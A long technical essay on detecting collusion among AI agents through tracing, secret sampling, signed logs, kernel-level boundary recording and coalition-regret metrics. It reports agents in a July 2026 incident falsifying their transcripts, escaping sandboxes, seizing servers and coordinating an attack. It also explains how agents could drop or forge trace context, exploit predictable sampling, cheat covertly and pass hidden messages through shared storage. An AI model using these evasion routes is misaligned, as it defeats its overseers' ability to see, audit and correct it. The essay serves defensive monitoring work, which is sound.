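If an agent deliberately drops its trace context, the record may look just like one where a queue lost the context by accident. How easily an operator can tell the two apart depends on how many accidental breaks there are.

Suppose agents make 1,000 handoffs a day and each has a 20% chance of breaking by accident. The operator should expect about 200 accidental breaks a day, with a standard deviation of about 13, so 25 deliberate breaks would raise the total by only about two standard deviations. At a rate of 8.55%, the standard deviation is about nine, and 18 deliberate breaks would be about as hard to notice. So when the accidental rate falls by more than half, the number of deliberate breaks that would be this hard to notice falls by less than a third. At 0.1%, the operator should expect one accidental break a day, and a day with four would already be unusual.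 If accidental breaks come in clusters, as they would when many agents use the same faulty library, daily totals vary more, so a larger number of deliberate breaks could go unnoticed.

Counting breaks separately for each route is more sensitive than counting them all together. Before repair, the 240 calls in the TikTok study showed breaks in about 90% of daily observations, so one more missing link on such a route would give no reason to investigate. A single loss would be worth investigating on a route whose last 1,000 links are all intact.

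## Agents that drop or forge trace context

Tracing software for ordinary services relies on every program to report its own work truthfully. A program may lose the trace context through a bug, but it gains nothing by hiding or inventing records. Agents sometimes do have something to gain, as in July 2026, when some falsified parts of their own transcripts. An agent that can run commands can often influence the trace context of its requests too. It could mislead an investigator in three ways:

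- It could omit the context. Under W3C's rules, a program that receives no valid `traceparent` starts a new trace, just as it does after an accidental break.
- It could supply false context, such as the trace ID of an unrelated task. Nothing in the header proves that the sender belongs to that trace, so the receiving program files the work under the wrong request.
- It could pass on the context correctly but misbehave only when it expects that nobody is recording. The operator's traces would then be accurate and properly linked, but would show only good behaviour.

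The security section of W3C's specification is mostly about strangers who send requests to a public service. If the service continued every trace it received, a stranger could overload it with tracing work, run up its bill or reuse trace IDs until the monitoring data became useless. W3C suggests limiting the rate of recording and treating logged-in callers differently from anonymous ones. Neither measure helps much against a colluding agent, which has a valid login and an assigned task, and may need to forge only one ID.

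### Why programs should not trust the sampled bit

W3C calls the sampled bit a recommendation because callers may abuse it, callers may have bugs, and the receiving program may be busier than the caller and need to record less. If a program always obeyed the bit, a dishonest caller could keep its requests out of that program's records.

Ignoring the bit solves that problem, but even an accurate bit leaks information, because any program that handles the request can read it. Head sampling sets the bit's value before the work begins.

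The detection formula, 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ, assumes that misconduct is as likely in recorded traces as in unrecorded ones. If agents can tell which traces are being recorded, p should be replaced by r, the probability that a trace containing misconduct is recorded. An agent that can always tell can limit its misconduct to unrecorded traces, which reduces both r and the chance of detection to zero at any sampling rate below 100%.

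Even imperfect knowledge of which traces are recorded makes it much easier for an agent to misbehave unrecorded. Suppose the software records 100 of 1,000 traces, and the agent guesses correctly 90% of the time whether a trace is being recorded. The agent will wrongly think it is unobserved in 10 of the recorded traces and rightly think so in 810 of the others. If it misbehaves only in those 820 traces, r is 10 ÷ 820, or 1.2%. It would then have to misbehave in 245 separate traces for the operator to have a 95% chance of recording at least one case, compared with 29 if it could not tell which traces were recorded.

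The rule of three fails for the same reason. Three thousand clean traces would put an upper bound only on how often agents misbehave when they think someone is watching.

### Keeping the decision secret

Network engineers met this problem in trajectory sampling, where routers share a hash function. The internet standard *Techniques for IP Packet Selection* (Zseby et al., 2009) points out that anyone who knows the function and the selected range of results can predict which packets the routers will report. Keeping only the range secret is not enough, because a sender who knows the function can still prepare a large set of packets that the routers will either all report or all ignore.

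Ordinary head sampling by trace ID has the same weakness if the rule is public. Zseby and colleagues recommend using a cryptographic hash function with a secret key to fix this. In a multi-agent system, the tracing software would hash each trace ID together with a key that no agent can access, and keep the trace if the result fell in the selected range. Each trace would still be kept or dropped as a whole. The decisions would look random to the agents, even if they chose the trace IDs themselves.

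A secret key gives much less protection with a weak hash function. For one simple type, a sender who knew what had happened to about 2/p packets, where p is the sampling rate (200 packets at 1%), could prepare more packets that the routers would treat alike. The standard still required a weaker function for compliance, because routers handle very many packets and cryptographic functions took about seven to ten times as long to compute. A company whose agents take on a few hundred tasks a day can easily use a cryptographic function.

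Senders can also learn from outcomes. Zseby and colleagues give the examples of a bill based on sampled traffic and an attacker who notices that a security system has blocked one of their machines. An agent could learn something similar if its operator told it which past runs someone had reviewed. Because the same ID always gets the same decision, an ID that escaped recording once would escape again. The operator should therefore change the key regularly, at about the same time at every recording point. Traces already under way would need to keep their old key, or the software might save only part of a long run.

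*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence that models can learn to avoid a predictable check. During training, one set of audits targeted answers whose two automated scores differed by more than a fixed amount. An excess 3.7% of answers fell just below that threshold, with a wide uncertainty range of 0.1% to 7.5%. With random audits, the excess was 0.1%.

If an operator can record everything, a simpler option is to wait until a run ends and then choose at random which transcripts to read. The agent can't discover the choice while it works because the operator hasn't made it yet.

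### Identifiers the agent does not control

An agent can drop or forge trace context even when sampling is secret. To counter this, the operator can send all of the agent's requests through a *gateway*, a separate program that recognises the agent by its login. The gateway removes any trace context the agent supplied, looks up the agent's assigned task and adds the correct trace ID. It can also store the context it removed, marked as unverified, because a mismatch with the correct ID may be worth investigating.

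W3C allows a service to restart traces at a boundary where trust changes, but asks vendors to do so rarely because each restart makes traces harder to join. A gateway that stores both the old and new IDs avoids most of that difficulty, but it can attach only the ID of the task the agent is supposed to be doing. On Tuesday, the gateway would have correctly labelled agent B's work as the invoice clean-up, without recording that a note from Monday had influenced it.

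With a gateway in place, a request that reaches a tool without trace context must have bypassed the gateway or passed through a faulty program. Where accidental breaks are rare, either is worth checking. *HANSARD* (2026) applies a similar idea to detecting missing records. It proposes recording programs, separate from the agents, at five points: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, writes to memory and delegation. Each program numbers the entries for its channel in order, so a missing entry leaves a gap in the numbering.

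Gaps in message numbering can reveal missing messages only on a channel where a program numbers them. In July 2026 the agents wrote to each other through a package cache, so numbering the messages on an official channel would have revealed nothing. A complete record of tool calls would have included the commands they used to post, but someone would still have had to recognise those commands as messages.

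### Signed logs and witnesses

A log that only one party writes can't settle a dispute about what that party did. In the system that Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007) describe in *PeerReview*, each machine or program on a network, called a *node*, gives other nodes signed evidence of what its log contains. If the planner and implementer in the billing system were nodes, a message between them would work like this:

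1. The planner adds the message to its log as entry k, with a sequence number sₖ, a type tₖ (such as "send") and content cₖ. It then computes hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁ ‖ sₖ ‖ tₖ ‖ H(cₖ)), where H is a hash function and ‖ joins values together. Each hash depends on the previous one, so changing an old entry would change every later hash.
2. The planner sends the message with a signed copy of sₖ and hₖ, called an *authenticator*.
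3. The implementer checks the signature, logs the message and replies with an authenticator for its own new entry. It can't later deny that it received the message.
4. Each passes the other's authenticators to *witnesses*, nodes assigned to check on the sender. The witnesses ask the planner for its log. If the planner has changed or removed an entry, the hashes don't match. If it keeps two versions of its log for different readers, it can't produce one chain that fits all the authenticators.
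5. The witnesses run a trusted copy of the planner's software on the logged inputs and check that it produces the logged outputs.

Haeberlen and colleagues prove that if a node breaks the rules in a way that affects an honest node, even indirectly, the honest nodes eventually expose or permanently suspect at least one of the nodes involved. They also prove that honest nodes never expose each other. A node that fails to answer remains only a suspect, because it may just be slow.

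Catching every such fault requires a number of messages that grows with the square of the number of nodes. Accepting a small risk of failure greatly reduces that number. With 1,200 nodes, up to 10% of them dishonest, the full guarantee requires 120 witnesses per node. Haeberlen and colleagues' formula shows that six per node are enough to keep the chance that at least one node has only dishonest witnesses below 1%. If 700 of the 1,200 nodes were dishonest, roughly the share of agents on the July 2026 board that joined the attack, the formula would give 22. But agents that recruit each other could recruit witnesses too, so an operator would do better to use witnesses that are not agents.

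PeerReview can show that a node broke the rules, but not how the damage spread. *Secure Network Provenance* (Zhou, Fei and colleagues, 2011) lets an administrator start with a symptom, such as a suspicious entry in a router's table, and follow its recorded causes back from node to node. The software marks each step black if it was legitimate, red if the node broke the rules and yellow if the node has not yet answered. Zhou and colleagues prove that any symptom of misbehaviour the administrator can observe leads back to at least one faulty node, even if an attacker controls many others. In the billing case, an investigator would ideally start with an overcharged invoice and trace it back to agent B's change, then the note and finally agent A.

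### What signed logs cannot prove about agents

Both systems assume that a node's software is deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input. Language models often give different outputs. An operator could log the model's answers as if they were inputs and replay only the program that carries them out. The replay would show whether the program ran the commands the model chose, but not whether the model should have chosen them. When agent A deleted a slow test, for example, it broke no rule that a replay could check. Haeberlen and colleagues make the same distinction between breaking a system's rules and acting against its purpose.

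Two colluding agents can hide a message by both leaving it out of their logs. The logs are then consistent with each other, and nobody else has an authenticator that contradicts them. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that messages two faulty nodes exchange in secret may never appear in the graph. Haeberlen and colleagues consider such faults to be of little practical relevance if no honest node can observe them, because the dishonest nodes then look just like honest ones. That is less reassuring for agents, because the harm may fall on someone outside the logged system, as it did with the customers who paid too much and with Hugging Face.

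Agents cannot hide an exchange by leaving it out of their own logs if it passes through a trustworthy program that keeps its own signed log. For example, the server behind the shared folder could record that agent A wrote the note and agent B opened it. The package repository could have kept such a log in July 2026. But *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (Graber, 2026) notes that the agents had exploited a flaw in the repository to reach the internet, so an investigator could not have simply assumed that its log was trustworthy.

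### Second records for AI agents

Agent software has barely begun to adopt these methods. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited 16 agent frameworks and found none whose records an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote them. Thirteen kept no such records, and the other three kept only a log that the software itself added to.

Dai and colleagues also tested how much a hash chain helps when only one party writes the log. They added one to a coding agent's *harness*, the program that carries out the model's tool calls and writes the transcript, and then made the harness write false records as it ran. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs, because the check only detects changes made after the harness writes the record.

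Checking transcripts against a second record worked much better. A separate program logged the traffic between harness and model, the processes started, and the files changed, and software checked this log and the transcript against each other. Using only rules fixed in advance, the software found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered transcripts. On an earlier set of records, the best AI reader without the second log had noticed only about half of the alterations. The software also found omissions that nobody had planted. In 19 of 28 runs, the widely used harness SWE-agent had rejected a reply from the model and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection.

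These tests covered single agents whose harness altered one thing at a time. They show that a second record can expose a false transcript, but they don't show that it can expose coordination between two agents whose transcripts are accurate.

Other designs have the recipient of a call write the second record. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that each service an agent calls should sign a receipt, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public log. The agent can't forge a receipt without the service's key. But a call that never happens leaves no receipt, and a service could collude with the agent's operator. Figuera also concedes that services currently have no reason to take part. *PCM* (2026) describes signed messages between agents, and outside witnesses who endorse a log only if it is consistent with every version they saw before. An operator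 who shows different histories to different people therefore risks discovery.

Speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle. In *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), checking each action before it ran and keeping a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a signature shows that a participant vouched for a record, not that the recorded action took place. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which an agent's signed and chained log passes every check and lists three emails, while the email gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. Comparing the records reveals the discrepancy, but the operator can't tell who sent the fourth email unless each agent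 has its own account.

### Whether sampling deters agents

Sampling that is too sparse to catch most collusion might still discourage it. Suppose an agent gains g if its misconduct goes undetected and loses L if someone detects it, and the chance of detection is p. Its expected payoff is (1 − p)g − pL. This is negative, so misconduct doesn't pay, when

p > g ÷ (g + L)

*ReplayAudit* (2026), which is about checking outsourced model training, derives an equivalent condition for a party that is indifferent to risk, misbehaves once and faces a penalty that someone can enforce. The p in this condition is the whole chance of detection, which is usually well below the sampling rate:

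| Sampling and monitoring | Chance of detection | Loss needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of traces, perfect monitor | 50% | More than the gain |
| 10% of traces, perfect monitor | 10% | More than 9 times the gain |
| 10% of traces, monitor that catches 60% of cases | 6% | More than 16 times the gain |
| 1% of traces, perfect monitor, evidence split between two traces | 0.01% | More than 9,999 times the gain |

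*Rent-Seeking Language Models* found that frequent mild audits worked better in training than rare severe ones, although in theory an operator could make up for rare checks with severe penalties. The experiment varied the audit rate and adjusted the fine so that the product of the two stayed constant. For each tenfold increase in the audit rate, the model's win rate with a separate AI judge rose by 3.9 percentage points.

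Severe penalties can also lead auditors to check less often. In a standard inspection game, where checking takes resources and the auditor chooses how often to check, the equilibrium audit rate leaves the agent indifferent between complying and misbehaving. That rate is g ÷ (g + L), where g is the agent's gain from misconduct and L is the penalty. If the penalty rises from 9 to 99 times the gain, the audit rate falls from 10% to 1%, but the rate of misconduct stays the same because it depends on the auditor's payoffs. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds this "paradox of penalties" in its model of AI oversight, and notes that later researchers have debated how far it holds in repeated games. An operator can avoid the problem by committing to a sampling rate in advance.

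A penalty may also push agents towards misconduct that is harder to detect. In a simulated example in *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026), the training monitor catches 90% of open cheating but only 10% of concealed cheating. By the inequality, a loss between a ninth of the gain and nine times the gain deters open cheating but not concealed cheating. The simulated agent ended up mostly working honestly on tasks it could solve and mostly cheating covertly on tasks it could not.

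Something similar may have happened in July 2026. The agents had good reason to expect an audit of how they had obtained their flags, because the published description of ExploitGym included one. In Graber's model of the incident, that belief is what makes an attack worthwhile, because an agent that expects no audit has no need to tamper with the evidence. No agent attacks unless its confidence that there will be an audit exceeds

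hazard ÷ (hazard + influence on the record)

Here "hazard" is the risk the agent sees in attacking, and "influence" is how much it and the other attackers can alter the record. If influence is four times hazard, the threshold is 20%. If the agents can't alter the record at all, the threshold is 100% and nobody attacks. Auditing is therefore safer when agents can't alter the record. Graber built the model after the event, and it covers only the several hundred agents who responded to discoveries on the board, not the few who made them.

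Warnings alone seem to have little effect on collusion. In experiments described in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), telling agents that their actions, their reasoning or both would be monitored generally reduced the severity of collusion only slightly. In one case, collusion increased significantly after an agent was told that its reasoning would be monitored.

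The inequality also assumes that the loss influences the agent's choices. The operator can ensure this for a program that learns from rewards. Idowu and colleagues cite simulations by Chica and colleagues in which a large enough penalty brought collusion between pricing programs close to zero. It is less clear what an agent would lose once its training is finished. Operators can copy, modify or restart agents with almost no effort, so a penalty attached to one version may not deter the next, as Idowu and colleagues point out.

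In July 2026, many agents had tasks that were probably impossible. An agent that will fail whether it behaves honestly or gets caught cheating has nothing to lose by cheating, so L is zero and no chance of detection below 100% would deter it.

Others risked failing their own tasks to help the group. For such agents, g must include the benefit to others. Suppose an agent would lose nine times its own gain if caught, so that a 10% chance of detection is needed to deter it. If its misconduct would also help 100 other agents as much as itself, and it values each one's gain a tenth as much as its own, g is 11 times as large and the chance needed rises to 11 ÷ (11 + 9), or 55%.

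## Recording agents from outside

Audits deter agents better when the agents can't alter the record, which is a reason to have a separate program write it. *Boundary tracing* means recording an agent's network traffic and system actions from outside the agent's own program. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduced the term in *AgentSight*. They argue that agent software changes often, but every agent must go through the operating system to start a program or open a file, and through the network to reach its model.

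### What the agent declared and what the machine did

Most agent tracing runs inside the agent program. AlSayyad and colleagues' framework replaces the program's public methods with wrappers that write one record when a method starts and another when it ends. It also patches common libraries for web requests and databases. But if the agent starts a separate program, that program has neither the wrappers nor the patches.

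Suppose the implementer in the billing example calls a tool to run the tests, and the test script starts a second program in the background:

| Source | Record |
|---|---|
| Transcript | Tool call: run the billing tests |
| Transcript | Result: all tests passed |
| Operating system | Process 4100 (the agent) starts process 4127 |
| Operating system | Process 4127 starts process 4131 |
| Operating system | Process 4131 opens the customer list |
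| Operating system | Process 4131 connects to an outside server |

The transcript contains what the agent declared, while the operating system's record contains what the machine did. The agent may have reported honestly and still left out process 4131, because it might not have known that the process existed. The operating system's record doesn't show that process 4127 was a test run or that anyone had asked for one.

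Agents also sometimes report actions that never took place. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) describes a proxy between an agent and its tools that records whether each call completed, failed, was refused before it ran, or crashed. An operator can compare this record with the agent's own account.

### How AgentSight joins the two records

AgentSight collects both kinds of evidence from outside the agent. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, after checking them.

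1. One probe copies the traffic between the agent and its model inside the encryption library, just before the library encrypts it or just after it decrypts it.
2. Other probes record when processes start, open files or make network connections. A filter in the kernel passes on only events from the agent and the processes descended from it.
3. A collector links the model's responses to the actions that followed. It uses the family tree of processes, timing (an action within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a response) and matching text, such as a file name that appears in both.
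4. A second language model reads the joined record and judges whether the actions fit the task.

Zheng and colleagues tried this on three cases. In the first, a coding agent had to build a program. The program's instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt, which made the agent send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, which covered everything from the page visit to the transfer. The second model gave the run a high attack score. In the second case, a research agent kept calling a search tool with the same faulty arguments, and the second model identified the repeated error as the cause.

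In the third case, six agents worked on one software project, and the merged record contained 3,153 events. It showed that the user-interface and testing agents sometimes held each other up because they needed the same locked files and kept retrying. A log of the agents' messages could easily miss this kind of contact through a shared resource. But these agents were cooperating as intended, and none of the three cases gives a sensitivity or a false-alarm rate.

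AgentSight adds little overhead. It slowed three programming tasks by 3.4%, 4.9% and 0.4%, an average of 2.9%, which Zheng and colleagues report as "less than 3%". *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later measured slowdowns of 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7% on similar tasks, which also average 2.9%.

### Leaving uncertain links out

Timing and matching text can point to the wrong process when several agents run similar commands at once. *ExecWeave* is more cautious and keeps four types of evidence separate: reports from the agent's software or model provider, records from gateways, records from the program that runs the model, and observations of the operating system. Each link in its graph is labeled with its source and whether the link was observed or inferred.

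When a command appears in a transcript, ExecWeave can search for matching processes that started shortly afterwards, within three seconds by default. If exactly one process matches, it draws a link and marks it as inferred. If two match, it draws no link.

Wong and Chen, who built the system, tested this rule with negative controls, cases designed to provoke a false link. When the record showed several matching processes, the software correctly left the command unlinked, while a variant that always chose the nearest match made false links. But when they removed the true process from the record and left one lookalike, the software could link the command to the lookalike, so the rule can fail when the record is incomplete.

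Such gaps are common with ExecWeave's portable collector, which works on several operating systems by checking at intervals which processes are running. A process that starts and ends between two checks leaves no trace. If a process lasts L milliseconds and the collector checks every T milliseconds, the chance of missing it should be about 1 − L/T when L is less than T. Wong and Chen measured the actual misses, with 30 trials for each combination:

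| Process lifetime (median) | Time between checks | Expected misses | Actual misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 ms | 20 ms | 18% | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| 16 ms | 500 ms | 97% | 30 of 30 (100%) |
| 36 ms | 50 ms | 28% | 13 of 30 (43%) |
| 61 ms | 100 ms | 39% | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| 263 ms | 500 ms | 47% | 17 of 30 (57%) |
| 513 ms | 500 ms | 0% | 0 of 30 (0%) |

The simple formula is roughly right at long intervals but too optimistic at short ones, probably because delays make the actual gap between checks longer than the set interval. A program can copy a small file in a few milliseconds, so even the fastest setting would miss many such copies. ExecWeave has a second collector for Linux that follows system calls as they happen, but Wong and Chen did not measure its overhead under the same controlled conditions.

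### Why the overheads differ so much

ExecWeave's portable collector added between 62.3% and 408.8% to running time, while AgentSight added about 3%. Much of the difference is because the researchers timed different things.

| ExecWeave test | Time without recording | Time with recording | Median added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 rounds of file work | 0.09 s | 0.47 s | 408.8% |
| 4,000 rounds | 1.29 s | 2.39 s | 85.2% |
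| 20,000 rounds | 4.12 s | 6.69 s | 62.3% |

These times include starting and stopping the collector. The shortest test took about 0.38 seconds longer with recording, which is four times its normal length. The same delay would add only 0.3% to AgentSight's longest task, which took 128 seconds. Agents also spend much of their time waiting for a model to answer, and recording file activity adds little overhead while they wait.

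Start-up accounts for only part of the time that recording adds. From the second test to the third, the work took 2.8 seconds longer and the added time grew by almost 1.5 seconds, or about half a second for each extra second of work.

Results from another system suggest that the collection method matters too. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu et al., 2026) used kernel probes on a similarly demanding load, 1,000 cycles of starting processes and reading, writing and renaming files, and running time rose by only 0.2% to 3.5%. A kernel probe does a little work each time something happens, whereas a polling collector has to keep checking for changes. The comparison is rough because Agent-Warden doesn't record network connections or model traffic.

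### Links that stay with a file

AgentSight would not have solved the billing case, because it follows one agent's family of processes. Agents A and B ran in different families on different days, and only the note connected them.

Agent-Warden tracks an agent's activity across processes by marking files. When a process descended from an agent writes a file, the kernel probe marks the file, and any process that later reads the file receives the mark. In a test by Cui and colleagues, an agent's script wrote and renamed a file, which an unrelated program then read. An ordinary application trace stopped at the agent, while Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs.

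Bao and colleagues' AgentLoupe goes further by giving each exchange with the model its own label, which passes to the processes, files and network connections that result from the exchange. In one test, an agent session wrote a harmful instruction into a file that coding agents read for guidance. A separate session later read the file and carried out the instruction. AgentLoupe linked the second session's actions to the exchange in the first session that produced the instruction. It recorded the sessions as separate chains joined by a reference, much like a span link.

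In the billing case, this would supply the missing link between Monday's note and Tuesday's change to the code, but it would not show whether agent B acted on the note or only opened it. Bao and colleagues have not measured how often their labels create false links or miss real ones. Agent-Warden's file marks exist only in memory, so restarting the machine on Monday night would erase the mark on the note. AgentLoupe slowed tasks by 4.5% to 8%.

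### Gateways, package caches and shared storage

An operator can record activity at the points where agents share tools or data, instead of watching every process. A tool gateway can log each call with its arguments, result and the agent's login. A package cache can log who requested or created each entry, and a shared folder or database can log who read and wrote what.

Recording agents from outside has to be set up deliberately. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to systems that use the Model Context Protocol, includes the protocol's lack of a built-in audit trail. *Mandato* (2026) describes a gateway that logs every tool call because the tool servers accept connections only from the gateway. Without that restriction, the log would miss calls from agents that bypassed the gateway. Gateway records can also be hard to connect to a task. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026),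 which concerns financial companies, reports that tools built without audits in mind carried no case or session identifier, so developers had to change every tool's interface.

A recorder's position determines what it can capture. In *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, Shaw (2026) compared four positions in one system. A wrapper inside the agent's program captures all the arguments of a tool call but not its network destination. A web proxy captures the destination and the main fields of the request, but not the tool's definition. A tool gateway captures the tool's name and arguments, and a hook in a coding agent receives what the agent reports. The records agreed wherever a position could handle a test case, except in five cases with an unusual argument, where the hook never queried the program that makes and records decisions. Depending on the settings, the system either refused the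 call without recording a decision or did not stop it and only increased a counter.

A log of reads and writes may reveal a group that no single trace shows. Suppose three agents at the billing company are working on unrelated tasks, and the shared folder's log contains these entries:

| Time | Agent | Task | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:02 | C | Invoice layout | Writes file 1 |
| 09:40 | D | Tax tables | Reads file 1, writes file 2 |
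| 10:15 | E | Customer emails | Reads file 2, writes file 3 |
| 10:50 | C | Invoice layout | Reads file 3 |

Each agent's trace shows it writing one temporary file and reading another, which is normal. Only the folder's log shows that the files form a loop between agents that had no reason to be in contact. An investigator can find the loop without a shared trace ID or an understanding of the files' contents.

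Ordinary sharing produces far more connections than secret sharing does. If 1,000 agents read the same settings file, that one file links 499,500 pairs of agents. Ignoring popular files would remove most of this noise, but like XNET's rule for popular destinations, it would probably have missed the July 2026 message board. A better filter would ignore files that staff or trusted software wrote and keep files that agents wrote, no matter how many others read them.

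In that incident, even a crude check of the package cache might have raised suspicion, because an operator could have noticed without reading any messages that most of the cache didn't correspond to real packages. On a first inspection, Wijk and colleagues judged that under 5% of the entries outside the message board seemed to come from legitimate use.

Working out which agent wrote which entry would have been harder. Until the service was replaced in early July, many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same login for it, so the login alone could not identify the agent. A log of reads would not have shown which messages influenced an agent, because the messages were directory names and an agent could see a great many of them with one request to list the cache.

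### What an outside record misses

AgentSight's probe can read encrypted traffic only if it is attached to the encryption library the agent uses. Bao and colleagues' system covers two common libraries and needs the right attachment point for each agent framework. A network proxy also can't read encrypted requests unless the operator arranges for it to decrypt them.

**Remote services.** When an agent calls a tool on another company's server, the local record shows the call and the connection but not what the tool does afterwards. OpenAI reports that the July agents used a public dataset to exchange commands and results with programs on Hugging Face's servers, so part of the evidence was on machines that OpenAI didn't own. Network records can also miss the final destination of a request. The agents reached the internet by having the package repository make requests for them, so a record of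 connections leaving their sandboxes could have shown only the repository they were supposed to use.

Several agents can run inside one process, and the operating system attributes everything they do to that process. In Wong and Chen's one test with a real multi-agent framework, all three references from agents to processes led to the same process, so a file it opened could have been for any of the agents. An operator can avoid the problem by running each agent in its own process or container.

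A storage log can show that agent B read a harmless-looking comment by agent A, but not that the comment had a second meaning for agent B.

Cui and colleagues also list some ways of accessing files and signalling between programs that their probes don't record. So even a log of every event a collector supports can miss some of what the machine did.

### Whether the agent still has to cooperate

Zheng and colleagues say that the boundaries where they record activity are tamper-proof, and that observation there no longer depends on a cooperative agent. This is largely right for actions on a machine the operator controls, because an agent that leaves a command out of its transcript still needs the kernel to run it. OpenAI's experience supports this. The alerts of 27 June and 19 July both came from security tools that detected unusual network scanning or unusual calls to identity services, and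 neither required an agent to report anything.

But the operator now has to trust the kernel, the gateway and the storage service instead. Cui and colleagues state that their system assumes the agent has not gained control of the kernel. That assumption would not have been safe in July 2026. According to OpenAI, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox on 9 July, and agents took over an underlying server on 19 July. They also gained administrator control of the package service, so even a signed log kept there would have been open to doubt.

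Recording agents from outside is an improvement only if the outside records are harder to tamper with than the agents' transcripts. They usually are, because altering a transcript may take one command, while altering a kernel's record requires first breaking out of a sandbox. The operator can protect the records further by sending them to a separate machine as soon as the collector writes them. Agents that later take over the original machine could then stop or falsify new records, but they could not erase the record of how they got in.

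A collector can copy a model's reasoning exactly from the network traffic, but that reasoning is still the model's own account of its behavior. An operator who wants to know why two agents exchanged a file therefore depends partly on the agents' explanations.

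## What a complete record can and cannot reveal about collusion

Even if an operator recorded everything its agents did, linked the records correctly and kept them where no agent could alter them, someone would still have to recognise collusion in the records. The evidence could be in messages, actions or *activations*. Messages are what agents write to each other, along with their written reasoning if the operator keeps it. Actions include tool calls, file changes and votes, and are recorded with their results. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it reads and writes.

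Ordinary traces include messages and actions but not activations. An operator with the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, can compute the activations later by running the saved text through the model again, but only if the record includes all of the model's input. Customers of companies that keep their models' weights private can't do this.

### Messages

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 planned in plain English, so a monitor could find their plans just by reading the messages. Other groups may be harder to catch this way. In *Who Else Is In?*, Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2026) found that agents could recognise partners in public discussion, while monitors with the full conversation often missed it. Motwani and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "secret collusion" for agents that hide their cooperation from their overseers. According to *What Do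 Collusion Probes Read?*, hidden messages between models can in theory be impossible to detect from the text alone.

Monitors also need information about which messages belong together. Makins and colleagues, cited in the same paper, split an attack among several copies of a model. The attack got past monitors that checked one copy at a time, unless the defender knew which copies were working together.

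### Measuring what a coalition gained

If colluders keep their plans out of their messages, a monitor can still check who benefits from their choices. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, first released in February, give teams of agents shared tasks with an exact scoring formula, such as dividing up software tickets or moving patients through hospitals. Each agent's reward depends on its own choice and everyone else's. Its *regret* is the reward it missed:

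regret = best reward it could have had, with the others' choices fixed − reward it received

To see whether a group within the team did unusually well, they compare averages:

coalition advantage = mean regret of the other agents − mean regret of the coalition

Suppose agents 1 and 2 form a coalition in a team of four, and talk agents 3 and 4 out of taking two valuable tickets that nobody else wants:

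| Agent | Best reward available | Reward received | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (coalition) | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 (coalition) | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 7 | 4 | 3 |

The coalition's mean regret is 0.5 and the others' is 4, so the coalition advantage is 3.5. The team's regret is its best possible total minus its actual total, which would be 32 − 23 = 9 if the four best choices were compatible.

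The measure can miss collusion. If agents 1 and 2 had claimed the best tickets first, agents 3 and 4 might have had no regret, because the formula compares each agent's choice only with the options the others left open.

The team's total can be even less informative. In the hospital task, Nakamura and colleagues told some coalitions to favour themselves without harming the overall result. When the coalition included the agent that controlled shared supplies, the team's regret matched that of honest teams, yet the coalition usually still gained an advantage. An operator who checked only whether the hospital ran well would have missed the collusion.

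An operator can calculate regret only if it can score every choice an agent might have made. No formula gives the value of every edit that agent B could have made to the billing program. The researchers also knew which agents were in the coalition, but an operator would have to find that out.

### When conversations and actions disagree

Nakamura and colleagues tested 19 models to see whether agents collude without being asked. They gave two randomly chosen members of a team a private channel, with no hint about how to use it, and compared the results with the same team's results without the channel. Another language model, the judge, scored the conversations from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 5. In a second version, the prompt told the pair to maximise its joint reward.

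| Effect of the private channel | Nobody asked for collusion | Prompt told the pair to favour itself |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 |
| Judge's score rose by at least one point | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 |

Averaged over all 19 models, the judge's score rose by 0.51 points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71), while coalition advantage rose by 0.31 (−0.52 to 1.19), which is compatible with no effect. This pattern is the opposite of the hidden collusion that the first column seems to show, in which agents favour their partners while their conversations look innocent.

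The counts are misleading because they use different thresholds. Any increase in advantage counted, but the judge's score had to rise by a whole point. If the channel had no effect on actions, advantage would still rise in about half the models by chance, and it would rise in 11 or more of 19 about a third of the time. The averages are better evidence, and they suggest that a private channel makes agents talk more like colluders but does not reliably make them act that way.

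GPT-4.1-mini may be an exception. In 50 pairs of runs, the private channel raised its coalition advantage by 2.18 (0.07 to 4.30) but raised the judge's score by only 0.13. Nakamura and colleagues chose this model for the larger test because its advantage had been high in the first ten runs, so 2.18 is probably somewhat too high.

Sinister language was also a poor indicator of successful collusion. In one test with Kimi-K2 agents, a pair gained a larger advantage when told simply to maximise its joint reward than when told to deceive and manipulate the others. A judge that looked for talk of deception would have focused mostly on the less effective colluders.

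Three people checked the judge by rating 36 of the conversations themselves. The judge agreed with the human consensus about as well as a single person did. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the three people's agreement with each other was 0.76 on whether collusion had occurred and 0.51 on whether agents had tried to persuade, deceive or manipulate others. A monitor can't do much better than this if people can't agree on the right answer.

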